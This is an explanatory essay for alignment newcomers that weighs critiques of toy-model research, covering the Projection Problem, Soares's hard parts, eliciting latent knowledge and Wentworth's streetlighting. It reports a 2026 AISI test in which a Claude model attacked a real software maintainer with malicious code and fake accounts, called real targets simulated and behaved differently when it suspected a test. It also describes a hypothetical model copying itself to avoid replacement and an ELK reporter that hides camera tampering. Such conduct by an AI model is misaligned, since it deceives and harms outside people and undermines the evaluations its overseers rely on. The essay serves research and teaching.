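A 2026 post on the EA Forum makes a broader complaint about demonstrations with language models. Its author accepts that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence, and thinks it reasonable to worry that such systems might collude, preserve themselves or carry out long deceptions. But the author objects to looking for these behaviours in current language models, and calls this the Projection Problem. The author argues that these models lack the prerequisites, since they cannot even behave consistently when a prompt is slightly reworded.

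Suppose a fellow tells a model to pursue a goal at all costs, then lets it discover that its developers plan to replace it. Any action it takes will put one instruction ahead of another. If the model copies itself to another computer, the fellow may report an instinct for self-preservation. According to the post, the result shows only that the model can reason through a story and that its training did not settle what to do when instructions conflict. The author compares this to predicting that future AI will be deeply spiritual because a current model can write about universal oneness.

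The post distinguishes a misaligned AI, which pursues its own goals against people's interests, from a failure to align, in which a system doesn't do what its makers trained it to do. The author thinks current models are dangerous because they are messy rather than powerful, and that researchers who call every failure scheming will have lost credibility by the time a real schemer appears.

It is an opinion piece, and its author says it does not apply to all safety research. It names no experiment that makes the mistake, so readers can't judge how common it is. The distinction is still useful advice for a newcomer. The fellow could reword the scenario 20 ways, or remove the instruction to pursue the goal at all costs, and see whether the behaviour persists. If the behaviour disappears, she should not call it an instinct.

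### When the current model is the danger

Later evidence has undermined the claim that current models lack the prerequisites. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that the model went outside the exercise and acted against real people. In the worst case, without being asked, it tried to get malicious code into someone else's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the institute as saying that it had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting.

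Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. But the conditions were unusual, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. AISI asked people to interpret the incident with caution, partly because of how it had designed the test.

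Researchers studying how AI deceives people over many steps no longer need to treat today's models as stand-ins for future ones. A model that deceives a software maintainer this way is a problem in its own right, whatever it implies about superintelligence.

The follow-up investigation also weakens the argument that a model in an experiment is only reasoning within a story. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 had described its real targets as simulated in its reasoning, often citing evidence that did not support this. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, since it may say the same thing when it isn't.

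Researchers reconstructed the situation in a simulated environment and added more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone, but it attacked just as often when allowed to continue with the task. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when its notes explicitly told it not to.

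This supports part of the EA Forum post. A model that condemns an action when asked about it but performs it during a task is messy, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this behavior probably came from a tendency to complete the task rather than a goal of its own. That is closer to failed alignment than to scheming. The post is wrong only in suggesting that such a system can't yet deceive anyone in earnest.

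The reconstruction is a simplified model of the incident. Its great advantage over most toy models is that the investigators could compare it with a real event. They had less to check their results against when they extended the work to 100 invented scenarios and eight AI models. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently in a setting it did not identify as fake.

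The incident does not rebut the EA Forum post's second complaint, that much research funded as a defence against extinction is really product safety, which AI companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. The post compares this to philanthropists paying to make self-driving cars safer, which is useful but speeds up the cars' adoption. Companies do have a reason to stop their models from attacking strangers, and Anthropic's later models did much better on the 100 scenarios, with Mythos 5.1 attempting delivery in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

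But these newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that. A company can advertise the lower rate whatever the reason for it, and its customers can't easily find out why the rate fell. Outside researchers who worked on that question would therefore be doing more than product testing for the company.

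## How a project can leave out the hard part

A research fellow can choose a valid metric, run the right controls and justify every simplification in her toy model. A critic may still object that her method works only because her set-up leaves out whatever makes alignment hard, though critics disagree about what that is.

### What critics count as hard

Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) is mainly about what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to carry over to many new situations, while the goals its makers trained into it will not. He compares this to evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants, until people became clever enough to invent birth control. An AI could likewise behave well throughout training and then pursue other goals as it became much more capable.

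Soares isolates the difficulty by describing an easier task, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This is easier because diamond is far simpler to define than honesty or human welfare, and the builders would not need the machine to accept correction. The remaining problem is keeping a very capable system aimed at one chosen thing, and Soares thinks we have basically no idea how to do that.

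Soares judges a research plan by asking whether it would help with this problem if it succeeded on its own terms. Wentworth, for example, has worked on the hypothesis that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. Soares doubts the hypothesis but counts the work as a real attempt, since success would help people find a particular concept inside an alien mind. He is less impressed by the proposal to train AIs to be truthful, because it assumes that someone can aim an AI at truthfulness and keep it there.

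Soares has the impression that most newcomers choose goals that have "little overlap" with the tricky parts, and that many of them study some local feature of current systems and call it alignment, but he gives no count. He also warns that he invented most of the dialogues in which he criticises other people's plans, and that he has probably misunderstood some of them. He supports work on other real problems too, because he thinks solving the one he focuses on is necessary but not sufficient.

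Someone can accept most of Nate Soares's premises and still doubt his conclusion. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* summarises a long exchange between the two men that began in late 2022. They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, seeks things useful for almost any goal (such as resources, or not being switched off), and does not reliably avoid obviously unacceptable acts such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that rewarding an ambitious AI for its results will probably teach it to avoid only the unacceptable acts its overseers can catch.

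Karnofsky and Soares disagreed about whether anyone could train an AI to do original alignment research without making it dangerous. Karnofsky proposed a deliberately mild method: take a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 and train it for about ten more episodes to imitate a particular alignment researcher. Soares still thought the model would become dangerous. Original research requires habits such as removing obstacles and reconsidering one's aims, and he expected the model to learn these from human examples well before it learned a restraint that would hold in unfamiliar situations. He was about 85 per cent confident of this. Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely. A fellow who is told that she has ignored the hard part may therefore be hearing one side of an unsettled argument.

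In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen describes the most important problems as "illegible", meaning that funders and mentors have trouble recognising them, and tells newcomers that no list of them exists. One of his examples is the question of what values are, which he thinks people have barely investigated.

Benson-Tilsen replied to the commenter who had listed recent results by comparing alignment to reaching the moon starting from the technology of Ancient Greece, an analogy he called tacky. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes and other lenses. Experiments in steering a network by altering its internal activity are like mixing random substances,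 which could lead to explosives and then rocket fuel. Theorists in agent foundations, who study the nature of agents and goals, are like mathematicians amusing themselves on the way to calculus. He added that he was not disparaging current research, since work that makes the risks obvious may help slow AI development and so do more good than alignment research.

The analogy partly supports the people it is used to criticise. Lenses, explosives and calculus all turned out to matter, and no Greek could have known which pastime would lead to them. We can rank the Greeks' activities only because somebody has since built a moon rocket. Benson-Tilsen's main complaint is that these routes are too slow, but whether they are depends on how far away the goal is and how much time remains.

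### Shell games

Benson-Tilsen advises beginners to practise finding faults in complete proposals for a safe AI, and to break about five before doing much else. He thinks people who work only on components will not learn to notice shell games, named after the street swindle in which the ball is never under the shell the player picks.

Benson-Tilsen's *Shell games* (2022) illustrates the idea with a medieval design for a perpetual-motion machine. Weighted bars on a wheel are supposed to swing outwards on the way down, so that they pull harder than the bars on the way up. When a sceptic asks what pushes the weights outwards, the inventor says the wheel's momentum does, but the sceptic points out that this slows the wheel. The inventor then has the weights slide sideways, which takes almost no work, and locks them in place. Something now has to push them back in at the bottom, so the inventor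 adds a ramp, which also slows the wheel. Each answer sounds reasonable because the missing work is always in a part that nobody is discussing yet.

A designer can also leave out the hard part by claiming that an AI system is safe because each of its parts is too weak to do harm, although the whole is powerful enough to transform the world. At some point the system has to work out how to have large effects. Unless the designer can say where that happens, the weakness of the parts is no evidence about what the whole will aim at. Benson-Tilsen suggests asking when the system gains new understanding, what determines the direction of its actions, and how much the design relies on human judgement. He accepts that a good design might have no fixed answers to these questions, just as different beams may carry a building's load depending on where people put the furniture.

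Yudkowsky's *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026) makes a related complaint about plans that postpone the one impossible step. Its title refers to the fable in which the mice agree to hang a bell on the cat and then realise that one of them has to do it. Yudkowsky quotes a childhood memory from Feynman's son, Carl, about an inventor seeking money for a generator that would run on heat from the air. The inventor had built half of it, which worked as far as anyone could test. The Feynmans went through the plans and found that the unbuilt half included a "heat exchanger" that was supposed to take in warm freon and cool air and put out hot freon and cold air.

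Geoffrey Irving has worked on debate, a scheme in which AIs argue against each other and people judge who is right. Yudkowsky asked him what property the judges would need, if not freedom from bias. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a bad argument appeals to most people, so that each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding judges makes it even less likely to be right. By Yudkowsky's account, Irving called the question a good one and said he might have to get back to him.

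The comparison with perpetual motion is unfair in one respect. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding its fault, because every known interaction conserves energy, so any combination of them does too. Nobody has proved a comparable law for AI oversight. If a fellow cannot explain what makes her oversight scheme reliable, her proposal is incomplete, but this does not show that completing it is impossible.

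### The vault, the diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a difficulty precisely enough to show how a project might leave it out. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many locks, sensors and moving parts that no person can operate it, so its owners train an AI to do so.

One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video that shows the diamond safely on its pedestal could result from protecting the diamond, swapping it for a fake, or tampering with the camera. If the predictor correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculations. The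 problem of getting that information out is known as ELK.

The obvious method is to train a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label the training examples, which include only cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. The owners hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully in cases that people can't follow.

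Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that might emerge. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and says that.

| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody comes | On the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
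| Training: a clumsy thief takes it in full view | Gone | No | No |
| After training: a thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | Gone | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which here can be the number of answers that differ from the human labels. The human simulator's loss is always zero, because it gives whatever answer a person would give. The direct translator's loss is the number of cases that people labelled wrongly, assuming the predictor itself was not fooled. If people made no mistakes, the two reporters tie, and the training data provides no reason to prefer the honest one. If people mislabelled 50 videos out of 10,000, the direct translator's loss is 50, so training favours the human simulator.

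Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator in the case of a tie, and they want a method that works even if the predictor reasons in an inconvenient way.

More cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled them all. Christiano and colleagues also consider letting a trusted person operate the vault and try to deceive other people, then labelling the video with what the operator knows. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. If the operator exploits number 9 and an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, the observer sees nothing wrong, and a reporter that copied the observer would be penalised in training. But a reporter that imitated an observer who checks all 100 would do as well in training as the direct translator, and would still miss any trick that depends on physics no person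 understands.

The owners could use AI assistants to teach people more physics, but the vault's AI might still learn faster than the assistants could explain, unless the owners spent far more on computing than it took to train the vault's AI. People could instead adopt whatever description of the world makes the best predictions, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so they would no longer know how to label anything.

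*ELK prize results* reports that Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, received 197 proposed solutions and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples already published, so the winners had not necessarily solved the problem. The organisers had a further counterexample for each main family of ideas.

One prize-winning idea was to penalise a reporter for changing its answer abruptly when the world has hardly changed. For example, a thief might raise a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. By the tenth attempt, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames. What happens to the diamond is nearly the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's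 answer switches from "gone" to "still there". The hard part is measuring how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its information as something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly too.

Even ELK fails Soares's test. Soares objects that an AI could gain abilities from sources other than training, as people gained most of theirs from culture, and that the reporter might then be unable to read its concepts. If the reporter became capable enough to keep up, its makers would have to keep it honest, which is the original problem. One respondent thought this amounted to saying that ELK might be impossible to solve. Evidently, a project can directly address what one expert considers the hard part and still leave it out in another expert's view.

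### A project with a trusted sensor

Suppose a fellow builds a simple vault in a computer simulation. She gives it a camera and puts a scale that always reads correctly under the pedestal. She generates 5,000 burglaries, in 1,000 of which the thief makes the camera show old footage, and labels every one using the scale's reading. A human simulator would get those 1,000 wrong, so training eliminates it. The final reporter is 97 per cent accurate on new burglaries, and she announces progress on ELK in her paper.

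In the original problem, nobody can correctly label the cases that fool people. Her trusted scale labels all of them, which removes the hard part. What her reporter learned is still ambiguous, because it may be tracking whether the diamond is there or only what the scale will read. These always match in her simulation, so the reporter's accuracy there can't show which one it learned. Outside the simulation, an AI could produce the same reading with a stone of the right weight.

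Her mistake would be easy to make. At least one reader of the ELK report proposed checking the AI against a sensor kept out of its training. An extra sensor could be worth having in a real vault, but it would only postpone the problem.

She could fix the project with a small change, using the scale to test the reporter but not to train it. She would train only on burglaries that a person could judge from the video, so that both kinds of reporter fit the data, then test on the 1,000 deceptive cases to see which kind she had trained. She could repeat this with larger networks or different training methods. The results might not hold for far more capable systems, but they would bear on the question that Christiano and colleagues left open.

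In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested their methods against a known answer in much this way. They trained a language model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. The researchers were able to discover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

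Cywiński and colleagues knew the word, so they could tell whether a method had found it, and someone who didn't know it could in principle apply the same method. The set-up is still much easier than the vault, since a single word is a simple secret and anyone would recognise the right answer. Ordinary questioning succeeded, so this model was also not very good at hiding the word. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and recommend trying the methods on more complex models.

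### The argument, premise by premise

The objection to the trusted sensor is an instance of a more general argument:

1. Some difficulty, D, appears only with an AI whose work its overseers cannot check.
2. The project's set-up removes D.
3. Nothing learned without D carries over once D returns.
4. So the project does not address the alignment problem.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if D is the whole problem, and Soares denies that it is. A more careful critic would conclude only that the project does not help with D, which is still a serious criticism if the fellow says it does.

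The first premise is more plausible for some choices of D than for others. The tie between the two reporters follows from how people label the data, so anyone can verify it on paper. The sharp left turn, by contrast, is a forecast. One writer who reread *AGI Ruin* in spring 2026 found that many of its arguments relied on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", with no indication of when an AI would qualify. The writer thought Christiano's expectation of gradual progress had held up better than Yudkowsky's views, and that safety methods need only survive the step from each model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

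A commenter replied that small steps in ability may not mean small steps in danger. Companies could find that their methods work on one model after another, until one is just capable enough to fake its results. Up to that point, the optimist and the pessimist would expect the same evidence. Soares had already protested in 2022 that his view does not predict much more warning than people have had.

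The word "only" in the premise is also doubtful. Järviniemi and colleagues already had trouble telling whether newer Claude models were safer or just behaved better because the scenario looked like a test, so a fellow may be able to study a mild form of D in a current model instead of leaving D out of the project.

The second premise is usually the easiest to check, by asking what the researcher knows that a real overseer would not. But a set-up may remove only part of the difficulty. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, whose replies Soares includes, worked on image classifiers. In their benchmark, the labelled pictures show faces with a word written on them, and the expression always matches the word. A classifier could learn to sort the pictures by either one. It is then given unlabelled pictures, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and is supposed to detect that two rules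 fit its training data and prompt a person to say which was intended.

The smiling-face task keeps the central feature of ELK, two rules that agree on all the training data and disagree later. It removes the other feature, that people can't tell which answer is right, because a person can look at the face and answer. Soares considers asking for labels a sensible tool but doubts that it teaches us much about how to aim a highly capable AI. Armstrong replies that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had run their course, at least temporarily, and that practical experiments were producing new theoretical insights. Both could be right if Armstrong's insights are about how to notice an ambiguity and Soares is worried about what to do when nobody can resolve it.

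The third premise is the weakest, because "nothing" is such a strong claim. In the discussion under Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, a commenter compared alignment with the history of language models. Researchers in older traditions had insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language, and that making them bigger was therefore no progress towards real intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale. The commenter argued that at the time it was unclear whether a program that wrote articles about unicorns was a first step towards general intelligence or a passing amusement. It might be just as unclear now whether interpretability research is a first step towards solving alignment.

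Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor and that progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attack on it. He proposed judging work by whether it generalises, meaning whether it will still be relevant after people have solved the rest of the problem and made changes that can't yet be predicted. He thought most work on current models failed this test, but he viewed interpretability more favourably. He said that field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as he thinks remains.

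The history of language models shows that experts can dismiss work that turns out to matter, but not how often they are right to dismiss it, since few people remember the unpromising ideas that went nowhere. Researchers who scaled up language models could also see the error fall as the models grew, while the fellow with the trusted sensor has no such sign that she is making progress. Wentworth's criterion is a better guide than popularity, but applying it requires guessing about changes that he calls unpredictable.

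There are also good reasons to start with simplified problems. Christiano and colleagues assume that their predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of which facts depend on which others, though no real network is so tidy. They argue that a method that fails in this simple case should not be trusted in a messy one, and that they can find such failures much faster than an experiment could. Success in a simple case is weaker evidence about messy ones, since it may be due to the simplicity. Soares's diamond machine is also a very unrealistic simplification, but it is useful because he removed the complications and kept the difficulty, whereas the fellow with the scale did the opposite.

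The third premise would often be believable if "nothing" were changed to "too little", but the conclusion would no longer follow by logic alone. The critic would have to estimate how much carries over and compare that with what the fellow might have learned from a different project.

### Theory without feedback

Theorists can go wrong in a similar way. Another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that agent foundations lacks reliable feedback, so its researchers may produce a lot of interesting mathematics without finding out whether any of it will be useful. People are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning when they can't check their steps against reality.

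Suppose a fellow who wants to avoid streetlighting decides to prove a theorem. She defines an agent as "calm" if it values being switched on and being switched off equally in every situation, and proves over ten pages that a calm agent has no reason to resist its operators. The proof is correct, but the definition already contained most of the conclusion. She also doesn't know how to train or recognise a calm network, so nobody can apply the result. She has followed the form of mathematics carefully but, like a researcher who measures a doubtful metric very precisely, she hasn't checked whether her definition corresponds to anything real.

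Theory can be partly tested against data. Wentworth's hypothesis about shared concepts implies that separately trained networks should represent the world in similar ways, and one commenter pointed to an experiment in which they did so even on unfamiliar data. Another commenter accepted that the mathematics might be sound but thought it left open the important question of whether a particular AI would use a concept widely enough in its own reasoning for its makers to aim the AI at that concept. Similar representations do not guarantee this.

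Counterexamples also provide quick feedback. Without training any networks, the Alignment Research Center could tell most of its 197 entrants why their ideas failed. But the organisers said some of the later counterexamples required additional pessimistic assumptions about the world. Because a counterexample only has to be possible, not likely, it can expose a gap in a proposal but cannot show how often the proposal would fail in practice. Some people doubt that such worst-case objections rule out an untidy combination of methods that works well enough.

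Theorists may also run out of time. Soares credits a few colleagues with working on the right confusions, but he would expect them to need a century, at the last decade's rate, to understand minds well enough to align them. Benson-Tilsen, who spent about ten years on the hard problem, says he does not know whether his mentoring of others succeeded. He warns that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will be searching where it is easiest to look, a warning that applies to theorems as well as experiments. Christiano and colleagues expected to need experiments eventually, once they had a method that worked in every simple case they could think of.

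## Why newcomers' projects might take this form

If the critics are right that many newcomers' projects leave out whatever makes alignment hard, this could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth describes two ways. The field may keep the people who pick easy problems and lose the others, or people may turn away from hard problems before they have really thought about them.

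Wentworth does not try to prove that the field is streetlighting, but refers doubters to other essays, including Soares's on plans that miss the hard parts. He apologises to the researchers he is dismissing and admits that he is treating them unfairly. His post may explain the pattern, if there is one, but it is not evidence for it.

### Alice, Bob and the people who stay

Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months in a programme such as MATS or on a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the vault and the camera. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to the technical side of AI policy. If she had persisted, she would probably have burned out or lost her funding. Bob works on debate, gets some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and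 funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. In each funding round, someone working on a hard problem has a 10 per cent chance of producing a legible output (one that a funder can judge quickly), and someone working on an easy problem has an 80 per cent chance. Anyone without a legible output leaves.

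| Stage | Still on hard problems | Still on easy problems | Share on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 32 | 1.5% |
| After one round of double length | 9.5 | 48 | 17% |

After two rounds, almost everyone who remains is working on an easy problem, although nobody has switched from a hard problem to an easy one. The last row assumes that funders wait twice as long before judging, so each person has two chances to produce something. About nineteen times as many people working on hard problems then remain, though most still leave.

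This calculation does not account for the value of the work. Wentworth accepts this, noting that under his model it is "totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". If the hard problems were dead ends, the same 32 people would remain, and the field would be better for it. A critic therefore cannot cite the number of people on easy problems as evidence that something has gone wrong.

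Selection also doesn't explain newcomers' first projects. In the example, half the beginners start on hard problems, while nearly all the survivors work on easy ones, so the fault should be more common among senior people. But if the survivors become mentors and offer only projects like their own, 98 or 99 of the next 100 newcomers will start on an easy problem.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive, Sam, who wants to build AGI first but also needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, but Paul's can just about be stretched to permit it, so Sam adopts a version of Paul's. The names clearly allude to real people, but Wentworth offers no evidence about any real company's decision. If something like this did happen, a fellow hoping for a job at Sam's company would have a reason to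 work within Paul's view whether or not she found it convincing.

### Carol and the blank wall

Wentworth doubts that selection fully explains the pattern, because he also sees individual newcomers drift towards easy problems. His third character, Carol, starts on the same problem as Alice. She runs into the difficulty of sensor tampering and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. In Wentworth's view, she has just begun thinking about the real problem. Within a few seconds she realizes she has no idea where to begin, and she goes back to something easier.

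She comes up with her reasons later. She may add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it, that an easier version will still help a little, or that her work is meant for the next generation of AIs, which will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He doesn't think it matters which reason she gives, because if someone talked her out of one, she would soon give another.

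That makes the account difficult to test. A researcher who sensibly gave up on the hard version after a month of work might offer the same reasons as Carol, and might also have a second reason if the first turned out to be wrong. The two differ in what happened before they gave their reasons, which outsiders don't see.

Wentworth mentions one piece of evidence, a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. He reports that participants very reliably introduced a false simplification and insisted that the level was impossible without it. This shows that people do this with puzzles, but every level has a solution, so the organisers could be sure that participants had given up too early. Nobody can be sure of that in alignment.

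One reader asked whether researchers really behave like Carol, since people in the field win respect for pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering. Another answered that they absolutely do, and that five years earlier researchers were more honest about it, saying openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else vaguely related to safety. That was a deliberate choice, unlike Carol's reflex. A third reader had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, legible work. This reader expected roughly the same proportion in an ideal world, because all beginners are useless at first and some improve.

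Some newcomers may never have learned about the hard problems, so they can't be avoiding them. A critic of BlueDot's introductory course wrote that it had dropped its module on agent foundations, and that three of the five articles in its short track on why alignment is difficult were about training models on feedback from people or other AIs.

Others may avoid the hard problems partly because the people who cared most about those problems advised despair. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, pioneered agent foundations and later more or less declared defeat. A researcher it had once funded thinks many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. In this researcher's account, its pessimism also encouraged them to assume the institute was wrong, since if it was right, everyone would die whatever they did.

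### What a short programme rewards

A ten-week fellowship favours the mentor's questions, and those that someone can answer in ten weeks. Ryan Kidd of MATS describes mentors, rather than fellows, as the programme's main client. They are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them take anyone they don't want. A newcomer whose question interests none of the mentors will therefore have trouble getting in. MATS also discounts research experience in distant subjects, which suggests the same thing. Favouring the mentor's questions may be no loss if a beginner's own question is usually worse. But it lets fellows complete a respectable project without having to decide what is worth studying, so the finished paper is poor evidence that they could.

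The paper then helps newcomers get their next post. Two people who replied to Wentworth described how this had affected them. One had burned out from concentrating on getting things done, and gave up alignment work partly because funders who had advertised for talent wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. The other thought almost all junior researchers were pushed to "paper grind" for too long, though one good paper was well worth having because it shows a person can do the work. This researcher had stopped grinding out papers and was much happier, and would have stopped sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress.

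Wentworth had said that physicists tend to see footholds on the hard problems. A doctoral student in physics wanted to help, but could think of no plan except applying to MATS, which sounded like "a great way to end up doing streetlight research". Someone replied that even a useless project would let the student meet people, hear the arguments for different approaches and then do something else. Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He expected the programme to use up the student's energy and hope, and to surround the student with people who would keep pressing for the wrong kind of work long after it ended. He would rather somebody gave the student $30,000 a year to think from scratch.

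Kidd defended mentorship and criticism from peers as extremely valuable to beginners. But he agreed that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and said he would like to fund some of them for a year or two without "6-month grant timelines looming over them". The longer round in the invented example had the same purpose. A funder who stops asking for results, however, will also keep paying people who haven't noticed they are making no progress.

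Lack of time may also limit how much scientific judgement newcomers learn from their mentors. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argues that university students pick up this judgement from their supervisors "by osmosis", a word Feynman also used, and that this method is dubious even over several years and worse over a few months. Someone who meets a mentor weekly for ten weeks has ten meetings, while a doctoral student who meets a supervisor 40 times a year for four years has 160. The letter calls for MATS to teach the philosophy and methods of science directly, and says its list of seminars included almost nothing about them.

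MATS replied that it was already doing much of this. Its winter 2022–23 cohort had workshops on breaking problems down and choosing a strategy, and fellows could discuss their research plans privately with staff other than their mentors. The curriculum included identifying threat models, working backwards from the goal, and builder/breaker, an exercise in which one side proposes an alignment scheme and the other looks for flaws in it. The letter's writer was pleased, and said that none of this had been visible from outside. At least one leading programme was therefore teaching the habits that critics find missing, though a list of workshops can't show whether fellows learned them in the time available.

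Some incentives in the wider field do not favour small, tidy experiments. Responding to a complaint that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are less rigorous than machine learning, one forum commenter argued that people in a fast-growing field can gain a lot of status by publishing quickly and making big claims. Without agreed standards, the commenter expected them to announce new research directions, invent terminology, use impressive mathematics that leads to no useful claim, and seek insiders' approval. A newcomer responding to those rewards might well write a grand theory instead of a benchmark. The commenter also saw reason for hope, because most people in the field believe the problem is the most important in the world and would not knowingly draw attention away from better work.

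Another commenter explained the same behaviour with a distinction from the economist Robin Hanson. People who soon see the results of their decisions try to be right, but when results come late or never, people do better by agreeing with whatever is popular. Nobody yet has results on aligning an AI more capable than people, but a fellow can find out this month whether her mentor likes her project, so she will learn from that approval. One person objected that researchers ignore plenty of feedback they could get by thinking hard about whether an idea makes sense. Researchers could do this, but a beginner has little basis for trusting her own judgement over her mentor's.

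### Objections to Wentworth's account

Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the problem. He believes most newcomers are fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who come through effective altruism clubs at universities, and that they lack the skills to start making progress on the hard problems. He thinks this requires roughly the skill level of a postdoctoral researcher in physics, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself.

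The figures for MATS do not fit this description. Only about 20 per cent of participants in roughly its last four cohorts had been undergraduates, according to a reply to the post, and about half were working professionals. Personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X, and AI safety student groups came sixth. MATS is one selective programme, so Wentworth could still be right about the wider pool. The figures do not affect his selection argument, which would apply equally to physicists if their funders demanded quick results.

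LessWrong members assess older posts in an annual review, and 94 people wrote reviews in the round for 2024, according to *voting results for the 2024 review*. One of them gave Wentworth's post −4 points, partly for its errors about MATS participants. This reviewer also thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning people are right to prefer problems they can make progress on.

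Suppose a fellow has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem worth 100 units, and a 1 in 2 chance of solving an easier one worth 1 unit. Her expected gain is 0.1 from the first and 0.5 from the second, so she should choose the easier one. Wentworth would reply that the easier problem is worth roughly nothing, because solving it removes no obstacle to human survival. The disagreement is therefore about the value of the easier work. Carol's state of mind is irrelevant to it, since she might flinch from the harder problem and still end up with the better one.

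Persistence also has risks. Another critic pointed out that experts' lists of the core problems all differ, so most experts must be wrong about something, and people who refuse to give up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The critic guessed that this had historically done about as much harm as streetlighting. If so, the field needs more people like Alice, who stopped when she saw she was getting nowhere.

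Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped to organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised as a rare gathering of people working on the right problems. He answered Wentworth's post with a parody in which a physicist named John chooses to dismiss other researchers provocatively rather than engage with them carefully, because engaging would require him to understand their work. In a longer comment, Gietelink Oldenziel called the post an unfair and uninformed dismissal of a lot of solid research, and said that sparse autoencoders and debate both deserved support. He thinks theory is neglected and perhaps crucial, and he worried that antagonising everyone else would make theory harder to argue for.

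Wentworth had already admitted to the unfairness, saying that a fair version would run to hundreds of pages. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving out the arguments, but readers who don't already share his view of the field have no reason to believe that the problem he is explaining exists. Another reviewer made the same complaint more rudely, calling it "armchair psychologizing" about why his opponents disagree with him.

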